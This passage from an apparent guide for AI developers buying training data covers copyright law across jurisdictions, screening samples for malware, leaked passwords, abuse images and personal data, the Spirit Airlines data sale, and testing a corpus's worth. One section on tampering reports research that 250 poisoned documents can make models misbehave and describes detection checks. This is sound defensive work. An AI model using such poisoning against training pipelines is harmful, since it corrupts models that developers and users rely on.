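That left Getty's claim that Stability had imported an infringing copy, the model itself. The High Court rejected this claim in November 2025. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, but found that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store Getty's pictures. Getty won a narrow trademark claim because some early versions of the model had generated images with its watermarks. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on the infringing-copy point, so a buyer should check the outcome before relying on her ruling.

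The London and Munich courts disagreed only in part. The Munich court had evidence that a model could reproduce particular lyrics, while the London court found that the model it considered contained no copies. A future English case could be more like GEMA's if there were evidence that a model had memorised Getty photographs.

The legal risk of a purchase can therefore depend on where the data is delivered. If a supplier sends unlicensed images to a buyer's server in London, the buyer makes a copy in the UK even if it trains the model in Texas. Delivering the images straight to Texas would avoid the UK copy, though US law would still apply.

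The British government proposed an EU-style opt-out as its preferred option in December 2024. Musicians, authors and film-makers objected strongly. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option, which left the existing law in place.

### Japan and India

Since 2019, Japan's copyright law has allowed copying for data analysis, including by companies. Article 30-4 covers uses that are not meant to let anyone enjoy the ideas or feelings a work expresses. It gives copyright owners no general right to opt out, but it doesn't apply if the use would unreasonably harm their interests.

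In its 2024 guidance, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gives databases sold for analysis as an important example of where the exception may not apply. If a publisher sells its articles as such a database, a developer that copies it without paying may lose the exception. As in the United States, an established market for training data can weaken a developer's right to copy without a licence.

India is considering compulsory payment. In December 2025 a committee set up by its industry department proposed that developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and that owners could not refuse but would receive royalties through a central body. The royalty would be a share of revenue from the trained systems, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee. At an illustrative rate of 1%, a developer with $10bn of relevant annual revenue would pay $100m a year.

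Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade body, dissented and argued for a text and data mining exception with an opt-out. The proposal it opposed would save developers millions of negotiations and pay small authors whom no developer would otherwise contact. Its main weakness is that the money would be hard to divide fairly, because nobody can say how much each work contributed to a model. Developers that have already bought licences would also want credit for them.

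### California

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022 and offered to Californians, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence uses. Developers must publish a high-level summary of their training datasets that includes:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serves the system's purpose
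- the approximate number of data points, and their types
- whether the data includes works protected by copyright, trademark or patent, or is entirely in the public domain
- whether the developer purchased or licensed the data
- whether it contains personal information or aggregate consumer information
- how the developer cleaned or modified it
- when the data was collected and first used
- whether the developer used synthetic data

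For purchased data, California's law requires slightly more disclosure than the EU template, because it mentions sources or owners. But the law doesn't define "high-level", and a developer might argue that "licensed news archives" is a sufficient description. The law also has no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably depend on the state's general law against unfair business practices. xAI sued to block the disclosure law, arguing that it forced the company to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

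Another bill, AB 412, would go further by requiring developers to document the copyrighted works they knew they had used and to answer requests from owners of registered works. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in 2025 to help copyright owners find out whether a developer had used their work.

Supporters of disclosure duties argue that copyright owners can't enforce their rights or negotiate a fee without knowing who copied their work. A novelist can rarely tell from a chatbot's answers whether a book was in its training data, and suing to find out is expensive.

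Opponents reply that nobody can compile a complete list of copyrighted works. Copyright arises without registration when someone writes a blog post or takes a photograph. The US register does not offer a searchable copy of every registered work, and many web pages don't name the owner. One person spending a minute on each page of a ten-billion-page corpus would need about 19,000 years to review it. Software is faster, but there is no complete set of works to compare the pages with.

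The objection is convincing against a duty to list everything, but much weaker against a duty to answer requests. An owner who sends in a novel gives the developer the text, and the developer only has to search for long matching passages. Purchased data is even easier to check, because a publisher that licenses 40,000 books can supply their titles and registration numbers.

### What to collect from the supplier

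A buyer that sells in all these places should collect the following at purchase. The supplier may no longer have the records a year later, and it has less reason to look for them once it has been paid.

| Record | Where the buyer needs it |
|---|---|
| Each source's owner, licence and permitted uses, including who may sublicense | Everywhere |
| Amount of data by source, medium and language, with collection dates | EU and California summaries |
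| List of domains, with the amount of content from each | EU summary, if the supplier crawled on the buyer's behalf |
| Crawler names, and the robots.txt file and site terms at each download | EU exception |
| Any login, paywall or block that the supplier met, and how it got past it | EU exception, and US claims about access controls |
| Countries where the supplier downloaded and stored the files | UK and EU copyright |
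| Name and version of every model that generated data | EU and California summaries |
| Whether the data contains personal or consumer information, and how the supplier cleaned it | California summary, and data protection law |
| Titles and registration numbers, where they exist | Requests from owners, including under a law like AB 412 |
| Whether the supplier sells the same dataset publicly or to others | Whether the EU summary must name it |

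The buyer also needs written permission to publish the details that the law requires. Suppliers often want to keep their customers secret, and a standard confidentiality clause could prevent the buyer from naming a dataset in its EU summary. The wording of the public entry is easiest to agree on before signing. For example, "licensed repair manuals in English and German, collected from 2019 to 2025" would describe a purchase without revealing its price.

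## Screening a sample for personal, confidential, illegal and tampered material

Once counsel have approved a test, the supplier sends a sample. It could contain a virus, a working password, someone's medical history or an image that is illegal to possess. The buyer should therefore store it on machines with no connection to the internet or the rest of the company. Only a few named people should be able to open the files, software should log each time they do, and no training program should be able to read them.

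Isolation also makes a purchase easier to reverse. In an ordinary training store, engineers copy files, backup software saves them and cleaning programs write new versions, but a buyer that rejects an isolated sample has only one copy to delete. Staff should record a hash of each file when it arrives so that they can later prove what the supplier sent.

The scans then run in this order:

1. Malware and secrets such as passwords, which can do damage straight away.
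2. Illegal images, before anybody browses the files.
3. Personal data.
4. Confidential business material, which takes more human reading.
5. Signs of tampering. This scan may involve training a small model, which the buyer should not do with files it may have to delete.

### Malware, secrets and illegal images

Antivirus software finds known malware, but some spreadsheets and model weight files can run code as soon as someone opens them. Engineers can convert documents to plain text inside the isolated store and work from the text.

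Secret scanners look for the standard formats of access keys and for long random-looking strings. A failed company's chats may include passwords to its customers' systems, and some may still work. Staff should not try them, because logging in without permission can be a crime. They should tell the supplier about the passwords so that the owners can cancel them. They should also remove the passwords from the text, because a model can memorise and repeat them.

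Child sexual abuse material is the most serious material a scan can find. Software computes a perceptual hash of each image, a code that barely changes when someone resizes the image, and compares it with hash lists from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation. This finds only images already on a list, so a buyer also needs a classifier to detect new ones.

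Scans for child sexual abuse material have to cover the whole delivery as well as the sample. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 confirmed instances in LAION's dataset, or about one in every 5.8 million links. A random sample of a million images would have had a 16% chance of including one. LAION withdrew the dataset and later released a cleaned version.

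If the software finds a match, nobody should open, copy or email the file to check it. Staff should lock the data store and call counsel, who will decide what to report and preserve. US law has no general exemption for AI developers.

### The trade in defunct companies' records

Company records are especially hard to screen for personal data because the people who wrote them never meant to publish them. Developers want these records for training agents to do office work. 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) gives the example of an IT fault, where a ticket describes the problem, engineers debate the cause in a chat, an email gives the solution and the code history contains the fix.

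The trade grew quickly in 2026. Protege, which helps companies judge whether they can sell internal data, had handled at least $100m of deals by August, up from about $30m in the same period of 2025, 财联社 reports. SimpleClosure, which helps start-ups close down, added data sales in April. By October it had handled more than 150 deals and expected to return over $10m to start-ups by the end of the year, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). These figures appear to come from the brokers, who benefit if founders believe old chats are valuable.

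A single sale typically brings $10,000 to $100,000, according to heise online's *Lucrative internal data*, which recounts a Forbes report. beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data* quotes Forbes on a larger sale by cielo24, a captioning company that closed. The largest sale in the table below is Spirit Airlines', which a New York bankruptcy judge approved on 17 November (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*).

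| Seller | Material | Sum | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit Airlines | About 100m emails, 500m Teams messages and other records | $10m | Google won the auction | Smalley |
| Warmly, a start-up that HubSpot was acquiring | Slack chats, code history, files and meeting transcripts | Up to $300,000 | The founder refused Mercor's offer | 财联社 |
| cielo24 | 13 years of chats, tickets and emails | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Sold | beSpacific |
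| Keelan Miskell's crypto start-up | Code | About $25,000 | Sold | Newsroom America |
| Keelan Miskell's crypto start-up | Workspace data | Probably about $15,000 | Payment pending in October | Newsroom America |

Google paid less than two cents per message for Spirit's records, even if the whole price is assigned to the messages and none to the code and spreadsheets. Google first bid $5m and Mercor bid $5.2m, according to 快科技's *谷歌花1000万美元买下破产公司数据 聊天记录也能成为值钱资产* (2026). Mercor then offered $7m if it could have the raw data and anonymise it itself. A buyer has good reason to want that control, because an outside firm may remove details that are useful for training, but the people in the records have good reason to object to the buyer receiving their raw data.

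Accounts differ on whether Google's purchase of Spirit Airlines data includes customers' data. George Washington University's *Google Buys Spirit Airlines Data to Boost AI Capabilities* (2026) cites court records showing that the sale excludes 97.5 million passenger profiles and about 50.2 million loyalty-programme records. Broderick (2026), in *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training*, lists booking and frequent-flyer information among the purchases. Both could be right if Google gets booking data that no longer identifies customers. Other buyers may want customer records themselves. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models*, reports that SpaceX has discussed buying such records from defunct start-ups to train its Grok models.

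### Who could consent

A US company generally controls its employees' work messages, so its directors can agree to sell them, or a bankruptcy court can approve the sale. Employees usually have no vote. Law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa thinks employers should get workers' express consent first, but no federal law bans these sales, Newsroom America reports. Some state laws go further, such as California's privacy act, which has covered employees' data since 2023.

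Spirit Airlines' flight attendants learned of the auction because their union found the plan in a bankruptcy filing, according to CWA District 2-13's *AFA-CWA Raises Alarm Over Personal Data Auction*. The records included payroll, tax forms and personnel data going back to 1986. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) argue in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly* that nobody who took a job there could have expected to help train an AI model. Both work for EPIC, a privacy organisation that filed a brief supporting the union.

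The original agreement protected customers much better than staff. Hong (2026) reports in *'Adding insult to injury'* that it excluded information about consumers but didn't specifically mention employees. US bankruptcy law may partly explain this. It restricts the sale of personal information that a company promised not to share, but only if the information came from people buying something for personal or household use.

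The union withdrew its objection on 9 November after winning better terms. Google agreed to exclude health data, drug and alcohol tests, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. An independent assessor, chosen together with the union, will review the data after identifying details are removed, and Google promised not to re-identify anyone. The employees may be unable to enforce that promise themselves. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji raised this problem with the earlier agreement, which the staff were not a party to.

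It took a union and 121 federal lawmakers to get those terms. Staff at a failed start-up rarely have such support, so a careful buyer should propose similar terms itself. It should also ask for the staff handbook, privacy notices and customer contracts that were in force when people wrote the messages. A policy that lets an employer read its staff's chats may not let it sell them, and customers may have sent information on condition that it stayed confidential.

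### Why masking names leaves people identifiable

Members of Congress warned in a letter published by Rep. Hoyle's office (2026) that someone could identify workers by combining their messages with operational records, crew bases and employment histories. Suppose an airline has 5,000 flight attendants, and a masked message reveals that the writer works at a base with 10% of them, joined in the same year as 5%, and speaks a language that 4% speak. If those traits are unrelated, only one person is likely to fit, since 5,000 × 10% × 5% × 4% = 1.

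Masking software often replaces a person's name with the same code throughout a dataset, which engineers call preserving referential integrity. This lets a model follow who asked for something and who did it. But if one message reveals who "Employee 4127" is, every other message with that code becomes identifiable. Hong reports that the flight attendants' union raised this concern about Spirit's data. A compromise is to assign new codes for each project, so that identifying a person's code in one project doesn't expose their messages in the others.

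Language models make re-identification easier. Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich found in 2023 that GPT-4 could infer traits such as location, age and income from people's Reddit posts with about 85% accuracy. Current models are much more capable.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, recommends asking whether a "motivated intruder" could identify someone using public sources and ordinary investigation. An assessor can test this by trying to identify people in, say, 200 masked conversations. The buyer shouldn't run the test alone if it has promised never to re-identify anyone.

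Another option is to avoid training on the messages at all. Surge AI, for example, builds training environments from company records. A supplier could keep the sequence of tasks and invent the company, the staff and the conversations, but a careless rewrite would still leave real people recognisable.

### How detector errors add up

Software searches for personal data by matching fixed patterns, such as the format of card numbers, and by using models that recognise names or medical details. Suppose a buyer screens one million records, of which 20,000 (2%) contain personal data. A detector that catches 95% of these finds 19,000 and misses 1,000. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 980,000 records, that adds 9,800 false alarms, about a third of everything it flags.

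At the same rates, 600,000 sensitive items would remain in Spirit's 600 million emails and messages. With a 5% miss rate, the chance that the detector misses at least one of an employee's 20 sensitive messages is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming its mistakes are independent.

A second detector with the same accuracy would cut the 1,000 missed records to 50 if its errors were independent of the first detector's. In practice, both are likely to perform poorly on nicknames, hints and less common languages. If the second catches only half of what the first missed, 500 remain.

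Deleting whole folders is often more reliable. If human-resources folders hold 12,000 of the 20,000 sensitive records, deleting them leaves 8,000, of which the first detector would miss 400. This is a good reason to exclude whole categories of records, as Google agreed to do with Spirit's medical and disciplinary records.

The buyer should then have people read a random sample of the records the detector passed. If 1,000 sensitive records remain among roughly 970,000, a sample of 300 has a 27% chance of containing at least one, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance.

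### Data protection questions for the buyer

European and British data protection law requires a buyer to have its own lawful basis for using personal data. Consent rarely works for staff records, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. Developers mostly rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that people's own interests don't override it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, accepted in a December 2024 opinion that AI training can pass this test. It is harder to justify using old work chats than public posts, because the people who wrote the chats expected privacy.

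The purpose for which data was collected also matters, so a company that collected bank details to pay its staff needs a legal justification for selling them to train AI. Constantin notes that in Europe a defunct company can't sell data it never had a right to. A buyer that ignores the problem may lose its model as well as the data, since the Board's opinion says that regulators can order a developer to erase either.

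Using information about health, religion or trade-union membership requires a further legal exception, and few exceptions fit commercial training. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban on using sensitive data covers the whole set. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the rules for sensitive data that remains after a developer has tried to remove it. A buyer should check whether the proposal has become law before relying on it.

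Sellers may argue that masked records are no longer personal data. The Court of Justice partly supported this argument in September 2025, when it held that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient with no realistic way of identifying anyone. But a frontier developer has better means of identifying people than most recipients.

People can also ask a company to erase their data, or object to its use. The company can manage these requests before training if the supplier keeps a protected list of which person each code represents, but they are much harder to handle afterwards. France's regulator, the CNIL, accepts in its guidance that retraining may sometimes be disproportionate and suggests measures such as output filters.

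Sending personal data out of the EU requires an approved route, such as standard contract clauses or a finding that the destination protects data adequately. The United States has its own limits. A Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, restricts access to bulk sensitive data about Americans by China, Russia, Iran and other listed countries, and by people and companies tied to them. These are some of its thresholds:

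| Type of data | Number of Americans |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | More than 100 |
| Biometric identifiers | More than 1,000 |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial data | More than 10,000 |
| Combinations of listed identifiers, such as names with device or account numbers | More than 100,000 |

The rule covers even anonymised and encrypted data, so masking doesn't avoid it. It bans sales to the listed countries, and a US company selling to foreign buyers elsewhere must forbid them to resell the data to those countries. The rule generally doesn't cover a purchase between two US companies, but the buyer could breach it later by giving a labelling firm in China access to the files. Suppliers that want Chinese customers, as Mercor does, need to check what their datasets contain.

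### Confidential material and contractors' old work

Business secrets can be harder to spot than personal data, because a spreadsheet containing a secret pricing formula looks like any other. Lawyers can start by searching for confidentiality labels, correspondence with outside counsel, and the names of customers and partners. A failed company can sell its own secrets, but usually not those it received from others under a confidentiality agreement.

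Contractors can also introduce confidential material through the files they upload. Wired reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and the supplier Handshake were asking contractors to upload real documents from past and current jobs, after removing confidential and personal information. Each contractor therefore has to judge what an employer would consider secret. The employer also usually owns the work, which breaks the chain of title.

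Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company can be liable for acquiring or using a trade secret if it knew, or had reason to know, that the person who supplied it was breaking a duty of confidence. A buyer that asked for real files from old jobs will find it hard to argue that it had no reason to know. The secret's owner can seek an injunction and compensation for its losses and the buyer's gains. If the misuse was wilful, a court can add up to twice that compensation. Deleting the employer's name from the files may not help, because an unreleased design is still secret without the name.

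The buyer can check document properties for company names and compare file dates with the contractor's work history. Asking for new work, such as a budget for an invented company, is safer because the contractor is usually allowed to use their general skill and the file contains nobody else's figures.

### Signs of tampering

Someone could deliberately alter training data to make a model misbehave, and a small amount of altered data can be enough. In October 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 altered documents could make models produce nonsense in particular circumstances. The number needed stayed about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the larger models trained on far more data. The researchers didn't establish whether this holds for much larger models or more harmful behaviour.

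If a delivery of one million documents contained 250 altered ones, a random sample of 1,000 would have only a 22% chance of including any, and someone reading the sample might not notice that a document had been altered. The buyer therefore needs to run automatic checks on the full delivery before training.

Engineers first count how much of the sample comes from each author, account and website. A forum account that wrote 4% of a dataset deserves a closer look. They also search for unusual phrases that recur in apparently unrelated documents. Most matches will be harmless, such as email signatures and legal notices, so someone has to review them.

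Hashes can show whether files changed after collection. If the supplier recorded them when it downloaded the data, the buyer can recompute them on delivery and investigate any difference. A match doesn't rule out tampering before the download, and a dishonest supplier could replace both a file and its hash. A list of hashes that an outside party has held since the collection date is better evidence.

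For a large or doubtful source, the buyer can train two small models inside the isolated store, one with the source and one without, and compare their answers to a wide range of prompts. An unexplained difference is a reason to hold back the source and investigate. Finding no difference is only weak evidence that the source is safe, because the prompts may not trigger a behaviour the source has caused, and a small model may not react as a large one would.

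## Testing whether a corpus improves the model enough to justify its price

A corpus can pass every safety scan and still be useless for training because it is full of broken text or repeats what the buyer already has. The buyer should run the quickest tests first, since a day of reading may rule out a corpus before the buyer spends a week of computing on it.

Suppose a supplier offers 10 billion tokens of technical manuals and articles for $2m, which is $200 per million tokens.

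### Reading a random sample

The cheapest test is to have people who know the subject read a few hundred documents and count faults such as missing pages, garbled tables and clumsy machine translation. They should agree beforehand on what counts as a fault.

If the readers find no faults in 300 random documents, the fault rate could still be as high as about 1%. This is the upper limit at 95% confidence, because if 1% of documents were faulty, a sample of that size would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Dividing three by the number of clean documents gives the approximate limit when the sample has no faults, so 3,000 clean documents give a limit of 0.1%. If the readers find three faults in 300, the limit is about 2.6%.

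These limits depend much more on how well readers spot faults than on the size of the corpus. If readers notice only 80% of faults and find none in a sample of 300 documents, the fault rate could still be as high as 1.25%. A few long manuals can hold most of the tokens, so a buyer that pays by the token should make each document's chance of selection proportional to its length.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to a sample the supplier chose. A supplier can find 300 good documents in a corpus where half are faulty, and 3,000 hand-picked documents would be no better evidence than 300. Even an honest supplier may send an unrepresentative sample, such as its newest folder. To prevent this, the supplier can first send a list of every document with its length and hash. The buyer then picks documents with a random number generator and checks the hashes on arrival, so the supplier can't repair the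 chosen documents unnoticed before sending them.

### Format and language checks

Software can check the format and language of every document for very little money. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI did this for an open model, removing pages from spam and adult sites, documents that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and text that wasn't in English. These steps cut a web crawl of 252.6 billion documents by 84.6%. A licensed archive should lose far less, so a large loss is a reason to question the supplier.

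The buyer should also ask for the original web pages or PDFs, because the program that extracts the text affects the text's value. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) compared extraction programs on the same 10,000 web archive files. Resiliparse produced 54.6 billion English tokens and Trafilatura 35.5 billion, but a small model trained on Trafilatura's output scored 43.3% on a set of benchmarks, against 40.9% for one trained on Resiliparse's. Trafilatura also took seven times as long.

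### Finding duplicates

Engineers find exact copies by comparing hashes. Near-duplicates, such as one press release on two websites with different headers, need a method like MinHash:

1. The program splits each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words.
2. It defines the similarity of two documents as the number of runs they share, divided by the number of different runs in the pair. If each version of a press release has 400 runs and they share 360, the similarity is 360 ÷ 440, or 82%.
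3. Ten million documents make about 50 trillion pairs, far too many to compare directly. The program therefore turns every run into a number with a hash function and keeps only the smallest number from each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their similarity, because any of the 440 runs could have produced it and 360 of them are in both.
4. It repeats this with, for example, 112 hash functions, which gives each document a signature of 112 numbers.
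5. It cuts the signatures into 14 bands of eight numbers, and treats two documents as possible duplicates if they match on a whole band. For similarity s, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is 96% at a similarity of 82% but only 5% at 50%.
6. It compares the possible duplicates in full and keeps one document from each group.

In Olmo 3's filtered web crawl, exact copies made up 67% of documents. MinHash removed 23% of the rest, and a search for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes removed 14% of the remaining text. Much of this duplication came from crawling the same sites repeatedly, so a publisher's archive should contain fewer copies. MinHash misses translations and thorough paraphrases, so some of the text it counts as new will add little.

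A small sample badly understates duplication within a corpus. If the buyer receives a random 1% of the documents, the chance that it gets both copies of a duplicated document is only one in 10,000. The supplier can solve this by running the buyer's program on the whole corpus and sending back the signatures, so the buyer can count duplicates before receiving the text.

### The price of what is new

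A buyer needs only a random sample to estimate how much of the corpus it already holds, because it compares each sampled document with its entire store. If it already holds 60% of the tokens, it would be paying $2m for 4 billion new ones, or $500 per million instead of the quoted $200. If format checks then reject a tenth of the new tokens, the price rises to $556 per million.

With a sample of 1,000 documents of similar length, an estimate of 60% has a margin of error of about plus or minus three percentage points, so the price per million new tokens is between $465 and $541.

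The buyer can use this figure to bargain, since 4 billion tokens at the quoted rate would cost only $800,000. The other 6 billion may still be worth paying for if the supplier has cleaner copies or can license text that the buyer had scraped without permission. But a buyer that only wants to show the model good text more often doesn't need a second copy. It can repeat the copy it has, as Ettinger and colleagues did up to seven times with their best web text.

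### What quality classifiers measure

A quality classifier is a program that scores documents. Engineers train it to tell a small set of good text, such as encyclopedia articles, from ordinary web pages, then keep the documents that score highest. Scoring can be very fast. Gowtham and colleagues needed 30 minutes to score 100 billion tokens with fastText, which looks at words and short phrases, and 1,290 minutes with BERT, a small language model. At those speeds, the 10 billion tokens on offer would take three minutes with fastText and about two hours with BERT.

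A high score is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on more strictly selected text generally did better on a science quiz but often got worse at predicting the good text used to define quality. This happens because the score depends on how likely a document is among good text divided by how likely it is among ordinary web pages, so a document can score well largely by being unlike the web. A low average score is therefore a useful warning of junk, but the scores of two clean corpora are of little use in predicting which will help a model more.

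A supplier can also raise the scores without adding any content. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in Wikipedia's style while keeping the same information. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and just over 7% of the documents went from rejected to accepted.

Classifiers make serious mistakes about dialects. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), language-identification software is unreliable on minority dialects and smaller languages, and filters based on Wikipedia mostly keep neutral, standard American English. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that African American Language is often underrepresented and misrepresented in open training corpora.

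Toxicity filters have a similar problem. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. One filter, a list of sexual words, flagged 76.8% of these sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Two students who read a smaller selection of the sentences would have kept 88.5% of them.

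The buyer may need the text that a quality classifier rejects. *BERnaT* (2025) found that adding dialect, historical and social-media text to a Basque corpus improved models on tasks in non-standard Basque without making the models worse on standard ones. If a classifier rejects 40% of a Jamaican forum and 10% of a newspaper, people who speak the dialect should read some of the rejected posts before the buyer discards them.

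Corpora on rare subjects need similar care. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz compared 26 subject areas and found that a popular "educational" classifier strongly favoured some of them, with science among the highest. Ship-repair logs might therefore score badly even if they are useful. Ettinger and colleagues partly avoided this bias by sorting web text into 24 topics and ranking quality within each one.

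### A controlled training comparison

The best evidence comes from training the same model with and without the corpus. Ettinger and colleagues start with a partly trained model and train one copy on 5 billion tokens of the candidate data mixed with 5 billion of web text, and another on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Both copies use the same amount of compute, so the difference between them reflects the data.

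A copy of the model trained further on web text alone is essential for comparison, because almost any further training may improve a model. Ettinger and colleagues report that one set of synthetic mathematics raised a test score by 13.2 points, but they measured that gain against the model before its extra training, so some of it may not have come from the new data. Adding multiple-choice questions made from Reddit posts raised scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by 3 points compared with training on web text alone.

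For the technical manuals, the buyer could compare a model trained on 4 billion tokens of the manuals and 6 billion of web text with one trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. If the buyer already has other good technical writing, it should use that in the second model instead of the extra web text, because the supplier's corpus has to beat the best alternative.

The buyer also has to repeat both runs with different random seeds, the numbers that set the order of the data and, in a model trained from scratch, its starting weights. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the seed could produce a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. At that level of noise, the difference between single runs has a standard error of 2 × √2, or 2.8 points, so a two-point gain could easily be luck. Eight runs on each side reduce the standard error to one point, which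 makes a two-point gain just large enough to distinguish from luck.

All 16 runs together cost about $11,500, less than 1% of the $2m price. Olmo 3's 7-billion-weight model trained at 7,700 tokens per second on each processor, so a run of 10 billion tokens takes about 361 processor-hours. At the $2 per processor-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, each run costs about $720.

The choice of tests can still bias the comparison. Gowtham and colleagues selected some of their data for its similarity to practice questions from nine benchmarks, then evaluated it on the same nine. Their model scored 32.14% on MMLU, against 31.98% for a rival method. That 0.16-point gap is far smaller than the noise in *DataDecide*, and the selection favoured their data. Benchmark questions that leak into the corpus can also create a false gain.

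A buyer should choose its tests in advance and never use some of them to select data. If the corpus covers pump repair, for example, general benchmarks may have no questions on the subject, so the buyer's experts should write their own from sources outside the corpus.

### Do small runs predict large ones?

Small training runs are a useful but fallible guide to which corpus will work better in a larger model. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora, in 14 sizes and with three seeds. In about 80% of comparisons between two corpora, the one that did better in models with 150 million weights also did better in models with a billion. Eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes were no more accurate with the same amount of compute. Small models often can't answer the test questions, so it helped to measure the probability they assigned to the right answer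 instead of counting correct answers.

Training settings can also reverse the result. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that slightly raising the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, changed which of two versions of a web corpus looked better. They also ranked 23 data mixtures with small models and compared the rankings with those from larger models whose settings they tuned separately for each mixture. The rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement, was below 0.75 when the small models used the usual learning rates and above 0.92 when they used very low ones.

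Using low learning rates is an easy improvement, but the buyer still has to decide what to measure. Wang and colleagues explain that at these rates the ranking mostly reflects how closely each corpus resembles the text used to check the model's predictions, so the choice of checking text is critical. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) give an example in which changing the checking text from web text to computer code reversed which of two corpora seemed better for answering questions. They also found that performance improved predictably on only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) as models got better at predicting text.

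In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks. It cut the average forecasting error from 3.56 percentage points to 1.99, but the forecasts are still too imprecise to detect a one-point gain with any confidence.

A more basic difficulty is that large models may benefit from different data than small ones. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared a raw sample of the web with five filtered versions of it. Filtered text worked better for their smallest model, but for models with at least 330 million weights and enough training, the raw sample beat all five. They estimate that, for the web as a whole, raw text might overtake filtered text at about 10³⁰ training operations, far more than any known training run has used. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found the opposite in German,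 where several passes over a small, good subset beat one pass over a larger mixture. The results may be compatible, since Mohri and colleagues also repeated their raw text many times.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about using small models to compare model designs, if researchers try hundreds of settings. They are much more cautious about using small models to compare data, because two models that predict text equally well may have different abilities if they learned from different corpora.

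A buyer should therefore run the comparison at two or three model sizes. A gain that grows or holds steady with size is much better evidence than one that shrinks. But neither *DataDecide* nor Wang and colleagues' work shows how well the method works for frontier models, because their target models had at most about a billion parameters.

### Putting a value on each source

A corpus with several sources needs a separate test for each source. When Ettinger and colleagues tested five synthetic subsets of Nvidia's Nemotron data, one helped and the other four did worse than natural text.

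The simplest way to value a source is to leave it out of training and measure how far the model's score falls. This gives odd results when sources overlap. If two suppliers sell nearly the same archive, removing either one doesn't lower the score, although removing both might lower it by three points. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages a source's contribution over every possible order of adding the sources, and would give each archive 1.5 points. It is a fair way to divide royalties but a poor guide to a purchase, because a buyer that already has one archive gains nothing from the other.

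Exact Shapley values are also impractical, since 20 sources form more than a million combinations and each would need its own trained model. Influence functions avoid retraining by using a trained model's internal calculations to estimate the effect of removing a document. Researchers at Anthropic applied them to models with up to 52 billion weights in 2023, but a 2020 study by Samyadeep Basu and colleagues found that the estimates were often unreliable for deep networks. Influence functions are better for investigating why a model gave a strange answer than for setting the price of a corpus.

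In a more practical method, Ettinger and colleagues train many tiny models on different mixtures, about five for each source, and fit an equation that predicts test results from each mixture's proportions. On models with a billion weights, the mixture of web topics this method produced improved the average result, although 13 of 54 tasks got worse. To test a new source, they treat the existing mixture as a single source and vary only the new source's share. By their rule of thumb, testing one new corpus would take about ten tiny models.

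### From a gain to a price

A buyer can estimate the dollar value of a gain by measuring how much extra computing would produce the same improvement. The buyer trains one model with the corpus and another without it, and keeps training the second until it performs as well as the first. If a planned training run costs $100m and the corpus would save 3% of the computing, the corpus is worth about $3m for that run.

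The buyer has to measure the saving with the corpus at a realistic share of the training data. A corpus of 4 billion tokens is 40% of a 10-billion-token test, but less than 0.1% of a 6-trillion-token pretraining run. Ettinger and colleagues keep small, valuable sources for a later training stage of 100 billion tokens, where they make up a larger share.

The price also determines how confident the buyer needs to be. Suppose the corpus is worth $3m if the gain holds at full scale and nothing if it doesn't. At $2m, the purchase makes sense only if the chance of success is above 67%, which small runs may not be able to establish. At $800,000, the price of the new tokens alone, a 27% chance is enough.

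## Acceptance tests for expert-written tasks and training environments

A training environment is software that produces new training data every time a model uses it, whereas a corpus is finished text. One fault in the environment can therefore spoil thousands of attempts.

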